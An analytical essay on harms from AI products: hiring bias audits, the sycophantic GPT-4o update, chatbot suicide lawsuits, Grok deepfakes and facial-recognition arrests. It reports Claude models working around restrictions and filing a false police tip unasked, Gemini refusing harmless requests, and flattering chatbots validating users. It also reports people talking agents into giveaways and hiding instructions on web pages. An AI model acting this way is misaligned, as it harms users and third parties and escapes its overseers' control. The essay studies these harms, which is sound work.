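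Roy and colleagues partly tested the validity of the models' judgments by removing required qualifications from CVs or adding desirable ones. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but it shortlisted every version when asked for a yes-or-no decision. Order also affected the results, as two models chose the stronger of two CVs less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for applicants listed first, so the direction of this effect seems to vary.

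These experiments test whether a model recognises the requirements in a job advertisement. An employer would have to compare applicants' scores with their later performance to find out whether the model predicts good work.

Name tests also don't measure the effects of other details that can reveal a person's group or put it at a disadvantage, because they change only the name. Keita and colleagues cite one experiment in which African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs, and another in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it mentioned awards related to disability. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* argues that a CV's language offers rich clues to an applicant's sex even without a name.

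The retailer's program described earlier, which penalises career gaps, would pass a name test because it would score the same CV identically under the name Emily or Greg, but it would still reject more women. A name test can detect something close to disparate treatment, but detecting disparate impact requires results from real applicants, whose careers differ.

For the same reason, removing names is only a partial remedy. It eliminated the gap in the Japanese study, but the men's and women's applications were otherwise identical, so no gap could have remained.

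When a privacy filter replaced names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests. Testing the filter or the model alone would not have revealed this problem, which is one reason to audit a complete product. Hiring software may extract facts from a CV, score them with one or more models, rank the applicants and pass only the top few to a recruiter. A tiny change in score can determine whether an applicant makes the shortlist, or it can have no effect on the outcome. Yashwant and colleagues, who work on such software at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, therefore measure scores, ranks and shortlists separately. In their example, changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set, but the stability of the ranking was borderline.

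A recruiter may follow a score, ignore it or try to correct it. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that a model's biased recommendations change the decisions of the people who review them, so human review does not necessarily remove the bias. Recruiters' own habits also matter. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at companies with more centralised recruiting. None of the experiments on language models described above followed real applicants to a job offer, so they cannot show whether such tools make hiring more or less equal.

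### Is a reversed gap the same wrong?

If an employer's model advances Black applicants slightly more often than equally qualified white ones, one view is that this is the same wrong as the older bias against Black applicants. A white applicant who would have advanced under another name has lost an opportunity for a reason unrelated to the job. Title VII protects "any individual", and Kline and colleagues point out that an employer whose decisions depend on perceived race or sex has engaged in disparate treatment. Gao and colleagues share this view and consider neither direction of bias desirable. Intent may be harder to prove when a model learned the preference by itself, but that difficulty is the same whichever group loses.

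On the other view, how serious a wrong is depends partly on what else happens to the people it affects, because avoidable harm is worse when it falls on people whom earlier discrimination has held back. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and expected about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. They found no evidence that any company disfavoured white names. A Black applicant rejected by a biased model is therefore likely to face discrimination from other employers too, while a white applicant usually is not. A small gap in favour of Black applicants might offset some of the discrimination by human employers.

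However, the Black applicants who gain from a model's preference may not be the ones who lost jobs elsewhere, and the white applicants who lose out may not have benefited from anyone's prejudice. If many employers buy the same product, it could also put the same white applicants at a disadvantage repeatedly. The argument that a model's preference offsets discrimination is weaker still for sex in American entry-level hiring, where Kline and colleagues found no average disadvantage for women. It is stronger for management jobs in Japan.

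The second view gives a good reason to think a reversed gap does less harm than the original one, but it doesn't justify an employer leaving the gap in place. The programme in *Weber* was deliberate and temporary, whereas an employer may not know about a model's preference, which may change with the next version or a longer prompt.

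## Ethical misalignment: products that work as built and still do wrong

A product can treat every group alike, work reliably and still harm people when the task it does well conflicts with their interests. One example is a gambling app that learns when each customer is most likely to place another bet.

"Ethical misalignment" has no settled definition. AI researchers often call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not want, whether or not those goals are morally good. Here, the term means that a product works as built but its aim or behaviour conflicts with values or interests it ought to respect. The developers may have wanted that aim or built it in without noticing.

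### Malfunction, misuse and discrimination

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. This was a malfunction, because the product failed at its specified task. Misuse occurs when someone departs from a product's intended purpose, as when a fraudster uses voice software sold for recording audiobooks to imitate a bank's customer. The wrong in discrimination is unequal treatment, so a gambling app that exploits all its customers equally does not discriminate.

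One way to tell malfunction from ethical misalignment is to imagine the product getting better at what its makers built or trained it to do. If that would make the harm worse, the fault is probably in the product's aim. A better weapons detector would raise fewer false alarms, whereas a better gambling app would take more money from people who struggle to stop.

What a product should be designed to do is a separate question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, as well as moral values. Following different ones can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a woman who is about to put her savings into a restaurant asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in her business plan, which she will also show to investors.

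| What the chatbot follows | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | Corrects the spelling and nothing else | It leaves an obvious mistake in the sums |
| Her intentions | Also corrects the sums, since she wants a sound plan | She might intend to mislead the investors |
| Her revealed preferences, meaning what she tends to choose | Praises the plan, because she returns more often after praise | Her habits may differ from what she would want on reflection |
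| Her interests | Warns her that she could lose her savings | It may misjudge what is good for her, or treat her like a child |
| Moral values | Also declines to exaggerate the forecasts for the investors | People disagree about values |

Gabriel argued that following one person's wishes, or even that person's interests, is not enough, because other people are affected too. The investors never use the chatbot, but they could lose money because of it.

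### How a substitute measure works against users

Few teams set out to harm their users, but many have goals that are hard to measure, such as building a chatbot that leaves people better off. The effects of a chatbot's advice may take months to appear, mostly outside the product, so the team measures what it can record immediately, such as how long people stay, whether they come back or whether they click a thumbs-up button.

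The substitute measure is useful at first, because people tend to abandon products that don't help them. The team then trains the product to raise that measure. Training favours whatever raises it, and both good advice and flattery can earn a thumbs-up. When better advice becomes hard to achieve, flattery may be the easiest way to raise the measure further. If the team also uses it to judge the finished product, the shift towards flattery looks like a success.

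A small invented example shows how little has to change. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to leave his job and live off a trading scheme. During training, each possible reply receives a score:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Here w is the weight the team gives to users' approval. A candid reply has a quality of 0.8, and 60 per cent of users approve of it. A flattering reply has a quality of 0.5, and 90 per cent approve. With w at 0.3, candour wins:

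candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74

flattering: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

With w at 0.6, flattery wins:

candid: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68

flattering: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74

In this example, training favours flattery when approval counts for more than half of the score, although nobody on the team decided that the chatbot should flatter people.

The hospital software that predicted the cost of care instead of illness went wrong in a similar way. The harm fell mainly on Black patients, so the result was discrimination. If a chatbot flatters everyone, an audit may find no disadvantaged group.

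Sometimes the measure is the company's actual goal. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, warns that a person may go to a chatbot for emotional support while the chatbot serves to maximise a company's profits. If longer conversations bring in more money, a company may want engagement whether or not it helps users. Measuring users' wellbeing better would not then change the product unless the company, or someone with power over it, cared about the results.

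### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

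OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

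OpenAI's checks before launch gave mixed results. The new version generally did well on the company's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

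The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied on clicks, users' preferences between replies and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of clicks. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on a test that measures it. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on what users liked in the moment, and OpenAI overruled the testers.

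By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said the launch was the wrong decision and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is probably a better measure, since people may come to regret following flattering advice. But it is still a stand-in for whether the product is good for people, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may remain satisfied with it for years.

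Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has a whole section against sycophancy, and that OpenAI had trained a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The product failed to meet that specification but did what it was trained to do, which was to win approval. A version better at winning approval would probably have flattered people more. It is therefore reasonable to count the case as ethical misalignment as well as a malfunction, even though OpenAI's stated values agreed with its critics'.

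### Chatbots and distressed minors

The flattering update lasted only a few days, but chatbots may do more serious harm to people who talk to them for months, especially children and people who are already unwell. Krook describes a loop in which a chatbot mirrors a person's low mood, the person confides in it further, and their state gets worse over weeks or years. Each reply in such a conversation might look acceptable by itself.

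The first prominent lawsuit concerned Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, formed a close relationship with one of them over several months and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that product liability law did not cover a service like its own, according to a passage quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected the free-speech argument at that stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed.

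Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google in January 2026, so the case never reached a verdict on whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

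The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, brought the first such case against OpenAI in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), summarises their allegations that over months of conversation GPT-4o fostered a psychological dependence in their son, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

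The word "misuse" fits this case poorly, at least for the subject of the conversations. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, and OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so withdrawing that update could not have fixed whatever problem his parents' case concerns.

Other families also sued OpenAI. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, Fortune (2025) reported. A later suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, brought up dark ideas unprompted to keep his son engaged, and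 neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

California's courts have brought many of these cases together in San Francisco. The group had 12 cases in June 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026) and 33 by 1 December, including cases about adults (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects the legal standard OpenAI must meet. None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict yet.

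State governments have also sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI's developer in early 2026 (Frances and Pierre, 2026), and Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company sought to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

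These suits claim both that the chatbots' replies were wrong and that they led to deaths, and the evidence for the first claim may be much stronger. A court can judge the replies by reading the saved conversations. It is harder to establish that they caused a death, since a teenager may turn to a chatbot because of distress that began elsewhere. A third claim, that companies designed the chatbots to make users dependent, rests on internal documents about what the companies measured, knew and chose to do. OpenAI's account of the April update describes a mistake in weighing users' feedback, which neither proves such a design nor answers the charge that the company ignored warnings.

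### What 1,331 incidents involving children add

In October 2026 Jiao and colleagues published a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could have harmed, people under 18. They drew 1,143 from the OECD's monitor and the rest from the other two public databases. They assigned each incident one main cause, or "failure mode".

| Type of main failure | Incidents | Share | Largest kind within it |
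|---|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% | Use that broke the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Only about one incident in seven came mainly from a fault in the model. A typical example of the most common kind of incident is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023. It discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, though an adult might not have objected to the same replies.

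The category closest to the alleged harms of companion chatbots, overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, has 146 incidents. In 49 of these, the main harm to the child was psychological. Jiao and colleagues argue that tests of single replies cannot detect such harm, because a conversation can create dependency over weeks even if no single reply breaks a rule. They recommend assessing whole sessions, giving guardians more visibility and requiring chatbots to escalate signs of self-harm.

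The largest category, with 59 per cent of harms to children, mixes several kinds of wrong and includes many incidents involving sexual images, so the figures do not show that all of these harms are cases of ethical misalignment. Ethical misalignment can also occur in incidents that the study counts as misuse. In 2023 students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues classify this as malicious use, but the app did what its makers built it to do, so the product's aim was wrong as well as the students' conduct.

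The coding is also uncertain. Two team members classified incidents independently, and their agreement on the main failure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) was at the bottom of the range that supports even tentative conclusions. The study, like the databases it draws on, probably undercounts harms such as dependency, which develop slowly and in private. It is therefore better evidence that many reported harms to children occurred without a faulty model than that any one type of harm is the most common in children's lives.

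### Historical images and a false police tip

In February 2024 users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some results showed people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

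Google's correction had a legitimate purpose. Image generators often reproduce stereotypes, and a user who asks for a doctor or a footballer has not asked for someone of a particular race. But the same correction falsifies history when it changes who served in the German army. The problem was that Google applied a good aim too widely. Google did not want the false pictures, but a model that applied the correction more consistently would have produced more of them, so it is hard to call the case a malfunction. Removing the correction would have brought back the stereotypes, so the product needed to distinguish requests about people in general from requests about particular people and periods.

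The second case concerns a product's actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July 2026, without being asked, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The tip had been marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the actions as minimal.

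This case is closer to a malfunction, since the model did something outside its task. The model was not incompetent, though, and a more capable one might have written a tip that detectives believed, which could have led them to waste time or question an innocent person. One possible explanation is that training rewards models more reliably for completing tasks than for stopping when they meet an obstacle. If so, the cause resembles that of the flattering update, with completed tasks as the substitute measure. The police tip also shows that a product can wrong people who have no relationship with it, even if it serves its user perfectly the rest of the time.

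### Whose values should count

The Gemini pictures offended people with very different politics, but many disagreements are harder to settle. Suppose an adult wants a companion chatbot that adores him and always takes his side against his brother. He may find it comforting, his brother may lose his relationship with him because of it, and other people in their society may or may not think it is anyone else's business.

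One answer is to let users choose, because they know their own circumstances and a company has no obvious right to decide how much comfort an adult should want. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly said that a single default could not suit users in every culture. It promised a choice of personalities and more ways to adjust the model's behaviour.

However, the product can shape the choice. The people in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model, and someone who depends on a companion may be the least likely to turn down its affection. Users also may not know which facts about themselves matter. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate the safety of three chatbots' advice on health and money. The same advice scored 5 out of 7 when the rater was given no information about the user, but 3 when it was told that the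 user was highly vulnerable. Adding details that people said they would normally disclose did not close the gap. The researchers did not systematically check the ratings against human experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

A second answer is to set limits that no user can remove. These make the most sense where the harm is severe or falls on someone who never agreed to it, as when a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm or lies to the police. They also don't require the product to work out who the user is, which it often cannot do.

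Somebody has to decide what an AI product may do, and at present that is usually a company. Its staff may impose their own moral views on hundreds of millions of people, or set the rules to protect the company from lawsuits. For example, a chatbot that refuses any conversation about suicide may keep its provider out of trouble but leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. Rules about single replies also fail to catch harm that builds up slowly.

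Rules made by legislatures and regulators would give a say to people like the brother, who are affected but are not customers. The rules would also bind every company. Without them, a provider that makes its chatbot less engaging may lose users to one that doesn't. OpenAI has said it is exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, but it could still ignore that feedback.

The main danger of public rules is that their makers may be unjust. A government could require chatbots to praise its leaders or to treat a minority's way of life as shameful, and a majority might support it. Even well-meant rules can fail. Krook argues that the EU's AI Act relies too heavily on telling people they are talking to a machine, because they can form an attachment anyway, and there is some evidence that such labels increase their trust.

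Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept for their own reasons. To find them, he considers starting from existing agreement, for instance on human rights, asking what rules people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, or combining people's views through voting or a similar procedure. Starting from existing agreement can rule out a law that makes chatbots demean a minority, but it gives little guidance about the adoring companion, because people have no such agreement about it.

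In that case, there is a good argument for leaving the decision to the adult, provided he actually makes it. A person who selects a flattering personality from a menu that plainly describes what it does has more clearly chosen it than the millions of people who received one in April 2025 without being told. The argument does not extend to a 14-year-old, and it does not entitle the man to the chatbot's help in harming his brother.

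## Misuse: uses the designers did not intend

An ethically misaligned product can do harm even when people use it as its maker intended. People misuse a product when they use it in ways its maker did not intend, whether out of malice, haste, thrift or misplaced trust.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends it, including the context and conditions of use. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this is the use specified in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. So if a vendor advertises on its website that its product can "screen applicants in seconds", hiring is part of the product's intended purpose, whatever the vendor's staff privately intended.

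Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not in line with a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition doesn't require malice.

The law firm White & Case complains in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the second definition does not explain whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines the purpose. Article 3(12) seems to answer this by naming the provider, but the objection has some force when one company builds on another's product. FoloToy sold a teddy bear containing a general-purpose model from OpenAI, so talking with small children was the toy's intended purpose even if OpenAI had never intended the model for that use.

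Misuse is harder to define for general-purpose chatbots, because providers offer them for almost any use. Providers usually define it with a policy that lists forbidden uses, but such a list does little to stop people from misusing the product.

### Four kinds of misuse

| Kind | What happens | Example | What tends to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone sets out to harm, deceive or exploit people | Scammers imitate a worker's colleagues on a video call and obtain $25 million | Refusing requests, closing accounts |
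| Careless over-reliance | Someone trusts an output more than it deserves | A lawyer files a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot invented | Warnings at the point of use, independent checks |
| Repurposing by a deployer | An organisation gives a product a job its provider did not offer it for | An employer screens CVs with a general office assistant | Contract terms, approval of new uses |
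| Gradual extension | An organisation widens a permitted use in small steps | A shop's watchlist of violent offenders comes to include customers who argued with staff | Regular reviews of actual use |

A remedy for one kind of misuse can be useless against another. A warning might have stopped the lawyer, but it will not stop the scammers, who already know they are breaking the rules. Closing the lawyer's account would make little sense, because the misuse was a mistake.

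CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's policy forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company does so anyway. The company would have changed the product's intended purpose and could unknowingly take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

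Gradual extension is harder to notice because nobody makes one large decision. Each addition to the shop's watchlist looks like a minor change to a use management has already approved. A year later the shop may be using face recognition in a way nobody would have accepted at the start.

The person who misuses a product may be its deployer, like the employer, or a user, like the lawyer. It may also be an outsider with no account, such as someone who hides instructions on a web page, hoping another person's AI agent will follow them.

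### What people do with ordinary features

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early study by researchers at Google, collected 191 cases of misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. It included attacks on AI systems themselves and deliberate uses that may cause harm, but left out accidents and malfunctions, so its figures are of little use for studying careless over-reliance.

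Marchal and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten cases of misuse exploited the products' ordinary features, and most needed little technical skill. Impersonation was the most common tactic, usually with a cloned voice or a fake video of a public figure. People also invented online personas, produced text in bulk and fabricated evidence. Only two of the attacks on AI systems themselves occurred in real use, and the rest were demonstrations by researchers.

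The researchers also recorded what people were trying to achieve. Since one case could involve several tactics, the percentages are shares of 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal. Shaping public opinion accounted for 27 per cent, making money from products and services for 21 per cent, fraud for 18 per cent, and harassment for 6 per cent. Sexual images of adults who had not consented appeared more often under profit (11 times) than under harassment (8 times), because people sold fake videos of celebrities or charged to "undress" people in photographs.

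Some of the behaviour did not break any rules. A sheriff's campaign in Philadelphia published favourable news stories that consultants had fabricated with AI, and activists recreated the voices of children who had died. Marchal and colleagues count such cases as misuse, even where a provider's terms allow them, because they can deceive people or exploit someone who cannot consent. A company that looks only for policy violations will miss these cases.

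AI companies can detect some misuse that never reaches the news because they can examine activity on their own services. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks misusing its services since February 2024, and that most used AI to speed up old methods. This fits the earlier finding about ordinary features.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers succeeded in a few cases, and Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The AI carried out much of this attack itself, whereas in most of the cases from 2023 and 2024 it produced text, pictures or sound that a person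 then used. The abilities it used, such as writing and running code, are ones that any programmer might want.

Agents also let people exploit a product in a new way, by talking it into things it should not do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were trivial, but the Instagram hackers of 2026 similarly persuaded Meta's support chatbot to hand over other people's accounts. Real attacks on deployed systems are no longer as rare as they seemed in 2024.

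Like the incident databases, these reports cannot show how common misuse is, because companies choose which cases to publish. There is much better evidence of how people misuse products, and most of it suggests that they use features that work as advertised.

### The Grok image-editing affair

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, notes that building a version into Musk's social network, X, greatly widened its audience. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person with a short text prompt, and its account would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women. Some did the same with pictures of children, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that the resulting images showed sexualised poses and sometimes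 physical harm.

In January 2026, the *New York Times* found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 41 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

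The campaign group projected its figures from a sample of 20,000 images. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. The group also counted people in swimwear and did not examine the prompts, so some of the 3 million images may show invented people or people who had consented. Even a small fraction of the total would mean a very large number of victims in less than two weeks.

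In early January, X first responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, welcomed the measures.

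The measures did not end the problem. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated material was still on the platform.

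Governments reacted quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

Almost eleven months later, Ofcom has not announced any finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to the company's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, but it dropped that part for now because X fixed the fault. Ofcom's powers over chatbots are limited because the relevant duties apply to services on which users encounter each other's content. These duties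 cover X, where the images spread, but fit less well when somebody makes an image in a separate chatbot and shares it elsewhere.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reports that the Commission's stated aim is to determine whether X met its obligations or treated Europeans' rights as "collateral damage of its service". The investigation was also unresolved in early December. A Dutch court moved faster, ruling in March that the app must be disabled in the Netherlands, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026).

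The affair also led the EU to amend its AI Act. Negotiators agreed to the change in May, and the final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release). The resulting ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit material showing an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

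Vergnolle doubts that the main problem was a lack of new rules. The Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks of its service, yet none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A proper assessment of Grok would have given good reason to expect this misuse, since "undressing" services were already among the misuse cases from 2023 and 2024.

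### Arrests after a face-recognition match

The Grok users acted with malice, so what they did is easy to classify as misuse. It is harder to say whether police misuse facial recognition software when they arrest an innocent person because it matched his face to a suspect's.

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A face-recognition search matched a blurred still from the shop's camera to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The search report carried a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, then picked Williams out of a set of six photographs. In January 2020 police arrested him at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Williams is Black, as are most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match in the United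 States.

A match is weak evidence because a large search compares the suspect with so many people. Suppose police search 10 million photographs, using software that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million:

expected false matches = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the thief's picture is in the database and the software finds it, it will be one of about 11 matches. If the picture isn't in the database, every match is wrong.

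Asking a witness to confirm a facial recognition match adds little independent evidence. The software has searched millions of faces for the one most like the thief's, so an innocent person it selects will probably look more like the thief than anyone else in the line-up. The witness's choice then largely repeats the software's result, though it looks like a second piece of evidence in the case file.

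Williams's arrest fits three descriptions, and each leads to a different remedy.

| Description | What went wrong | Remedy | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Police treated a lead as proof | Require independent evidence before an arrest | Black people could still come under mistaken suspicion more often |
| Discrimination | False matches fall more heavily on some groups | Measure errors by group, improve the model or stop using it | Police could wrongly arrest people of every race equally often |
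| Design fault | The product accepts a poor picture and returns a plausible face | Reject poor pictures, show several candidates, return nothing when no match is close | Police could ignore the uncertainty |

There is a good case for calling Williams's arrest misuse. The police, who deployed the software, carelessly over-relied on a report that carried an explicit warning. If they had looked for other evidence, such as where Williams was on the day of the theft, they would probably not have arrested him. Requiring such evidence before an arrest would also protect people of every race, whichever software a force buys.

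The term "misuse" fits less well when the behavior is common. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. If many trained officers disregard a warning not to rely on a match alone, the provider should expect others to do the same. It can then no longer treat the warning as an adequate safeguard, and the misuse is also evidence of a design fault.

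It is hard to tell from one case whether the arrest was discriminatory. Even a product with equal error rates sometimes matches the wrong person, so Williams might have been arrested even if he had been white. But false matches are more common in some groups than in others, and police databases may hold more photographs from heavily policed communities. Both make people in the same groups more likely to be wrongly suspected. Requiring other evidence would prevent many of the arrests, but those groups would still be wrongly suspected more often.

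Detroit settled with Williams in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a line-up held directly after one. The city also agreed to train officers about the technology's higher error rates for people of colour and to audit earlier cases. The terms mainly address misuse and, to a lesser extent, discrimination. They don't change the software, understandably, since the provider was not the defendant. A court or regulator that saw only a misuse problem would have no reason to examine the product.

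### Are tools neutral?

X's warning to its users relied on a familiar idea, that a tool is neutral and only the people who use it can do wrong. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A tool does nothing until a person decides to use it.
2. The same tool can serve good and bad purposes.
3. Whoever chooses a bad purpose is responsible for the harm.
4. The tool's maker is therefore not responsible.

The first premise is true of a hammer and mostly true of Grok, which edited photographs when people asked. But Grok did far more of the work than a hammer does, since the user supplied a sentence and Grok made the image and published it under its own account. The premise is even weaker for agents, which can take steps nobody asked for, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

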